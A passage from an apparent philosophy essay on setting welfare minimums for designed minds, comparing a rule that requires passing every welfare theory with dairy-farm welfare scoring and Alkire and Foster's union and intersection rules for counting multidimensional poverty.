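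The Brazilian results also bear on natural living. All ten enhanced farms kept their cows on pasture, but six of the 17 pasture farms were unclassified, nearly as many as the seven of 17 farms that kept cows indoors in free stalls. A more natural life thus went with the best results on some farms but did not guarantee the minimum. Among the farms that tethered their cows, all 16 enhanced farms gave them access to exercise, and none of the 14 unclassified farms did.

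One weakness of the classification is that a set of minimums can put very different farms in the same category, as the conjunctive floor does with designs. *A New, Practical Animal Welfare Assessment for Dairy Farmers* covered 60 farms, with 20 each considered bad, average and good by people familiar with them. The classification put 52 of them in the same category, although their measurements differed substantially. The judgements used to select the farms may have been wrong, and there is no agreed best measure of animal welfare to check them against.

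Other critics think the scoring still allows good results to hide important problems. *Sensitivity of the integrated Welfare Quality® scores to changing values* notes that people also dispute how much each measure should contribute to the result.

Welfare Quality scores the whole herd on each criterion, instead of judging each animal on all of them, because this makes it easier to advise farmers. Doing the same in a welfare floor would be a serious mistake. The formula gives extra weight to the worst-off animals, but a herd could still score fairly well on every principle even if each cow had a problem under a different one. The population divided between Bliss, Easy Wants and Scholar minds is an extreme example, because its averages pass a minimum of 0.3 on all three theories although no single member does.

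### Counting deprivations

Economists who measure poverty face the same choice between a single total and several minimums. Someone with a high income and no schooling might look well off in a total that converts everything into money. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, avoid this by using two kinds of cut-off. They first set a cut-off for each dimension, such as income, health or schooling, and call a person deprived in every dimension where they fall below it. Then they choose a number *k*. If *c* is the number of dimensions in which a person is deprived, the person is poor if and only if

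*c* ≥ *k*.

The union rule sets *k* at 1, so a person is poor if deprived in any dimension, and the intersection rule sets *k* at the total number of dimensions, so a person is poor only if deprived in all of them. Other researchers had already used values in between. Joanna Mack and Stewart Lansley counted people in Britain as poor if they had at least 3 of 26 deprivations, and a report for UNICEF counted children as being in extreme poverty if they had at least two.

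The conjunctive floor is the union rule applied to mind designs. It rejects any design that falls below the minimum on at least one plausible theory. If each theory were a dimension, with the same minimums as cut-offs, the union rule would count as poor exactly the designs that the floor rejects. A rule like Feinberg's, which rejects only designs that fall short on every theory, matches the intersection rule.

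Alkire and Foster use survey data on 19,752 Indonesian adults to show how much the choice of *k* matters. They count a person as deprived in expenditure if their household spends less than 150,000 rupiah, in health if their body mass index is below 18.5, and in schooling if they have less than six years of it. By these cut-offs, 30.1 per cent of the adults are deprived in expenditure, 17.5 per cent in health and 36.4 per cent in schooling.

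| Deprived in at least | Share of adults counted as poor |
|---|---|
| One dimension (union) | 57.7% |
| Two dimensions | 22.5% |
| Three dimensions (intersection) | 3.9% |

The union rule counts nearly fifteen times as many people as the intersection rule. About 61 per cent of those it counts are deprived in only one dimension. If everyone with either of the two less common deprivations were also deprived in schooling, the union rule would count only 36.4 per cent. If the three deprivations were independent, it would count about 63 per cent. The real figure is much closer to 63 per cent, so the deprivations overlap only a little more than they would by chance.

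Adding a dimension never reduces the number of people the union rule counts as poor. Alkire and Foster warn that with many dimensions the rule will often classify most of the population as poor, including people whom few would consider poor. A single deprivation may reflect something other than poverty. The intersection rule can count too few people as poor, since it excludes a person who lacks everything except good health. Alkire and Foster's method is now widely used. The Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre, applies it in an index with three dimensions and ten indicators that covers more than 100 countries, as OPHI's *Global MPI Country Briefing 2024* (2024) explains.

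Alkire and Foster also weight the dimensions unequally, giving expenditure half the weight and the other two a quarter each. With these weights, 57.7 per cent of the Indonesians are deprived in dimensions with at least a quarter of the weight, 34.6 per cent in dimensions with at least half, 18.0 per cent in dimensions with at least three quarters and 3.9 per cent in all of them. If credences replaced the weights, the same calculation could be used to limit the total credence in theories on which a design falls short. If designs' scores followed the same pattern, a rule that rejected designs only when that total reached one half would exclude 34.6 per cent of them, while requiring the minimum on every theory would exclude 57.7 per cent.

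Alkire and Foster think the union rule, which counts people as poor if they have even one deprivation, could be right if every deprivation were a terrible human rights abuse and the data were highly reliable. Archard's birthright argument treats a created mind's claim in a similar way, but estimates of a mind's welfare are not highly reliable. Alkire and Foster also suggest that if people who enjoyed six important goods tended not to value a seventh, that might be a reason to require at least two deprivations. A maker could not use this test with a mind whose values the maker had chosen.

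They regard any cut-off as somewhat arbitrary and recommend checking nearby values. In data on 45,884 adults in the United States, for example, their measure ranked Hispanic people as poorest, then African Americans and then white people, whichever value of *k* they used. The verdicts on the four invented designs can be checked the same way. Only All-rounder passes when the common minimum is above 0.1 and no higher than 0.35. At 0.1, Easy Wants and Scholar also pass, and at 0.36 no design passes.

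### Parts of welfare and subjects who already exist

The comparison with poverty is weakest in what counts as a dimension. Alkire and Foster treat health and schooling as parts of one broad view of how a life is going, so someone with too little schooling has lost something even if they are healthy. But if hedonism is true, a mind that falls short on objective-list theory may have lost nothing. The Indonesian figures show how quickly a rule covers more people as minimums are added, but they aren't evidence of how often theories of well-being disagree.

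Welfare Quality comes closer because it draws on rival conceptions of welfare, but its four principles do not each match one conception. Good health, for example, matters both to someone who values functioning and to a hedonist, since disease often hurts. Someone who values natural living could still condemn a farm that is acceptable on all four principles, and presumably would condemn the ten Brazilian free-stall farms that passed. To require a minimum on every plausible conception, the scientists would have had to set one for each conception of welfare as a whole, and then decide which conceptions were plausible enough to count.

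The other difference is that the people and animals these standards assess already exist. Calling someone poor is usually a reason to help them, so a government that counts 57.7 per cent of its citizens as poor may spread its help too thinly. Alkire and Foster suggest that a government with a limited budget could raise *k* until it could afford to help everyone it counted as poor. But when a maker rejects a design, there is no existing mind that needs help, so a high rejection rate matters much less.

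For the same reason, a maker has less excuse for lowering the minimums to what is currently achievable. Cows on a poor farm benefit from modest improvements, and an unreachable standard might give their owner no reason to make any. But if no mind design can yet reach the minimum, the maker can wait. A farmer deciding whether to breed another herd is in a similar position, because the calves do not exist yet and the farmer could build a better barn first.
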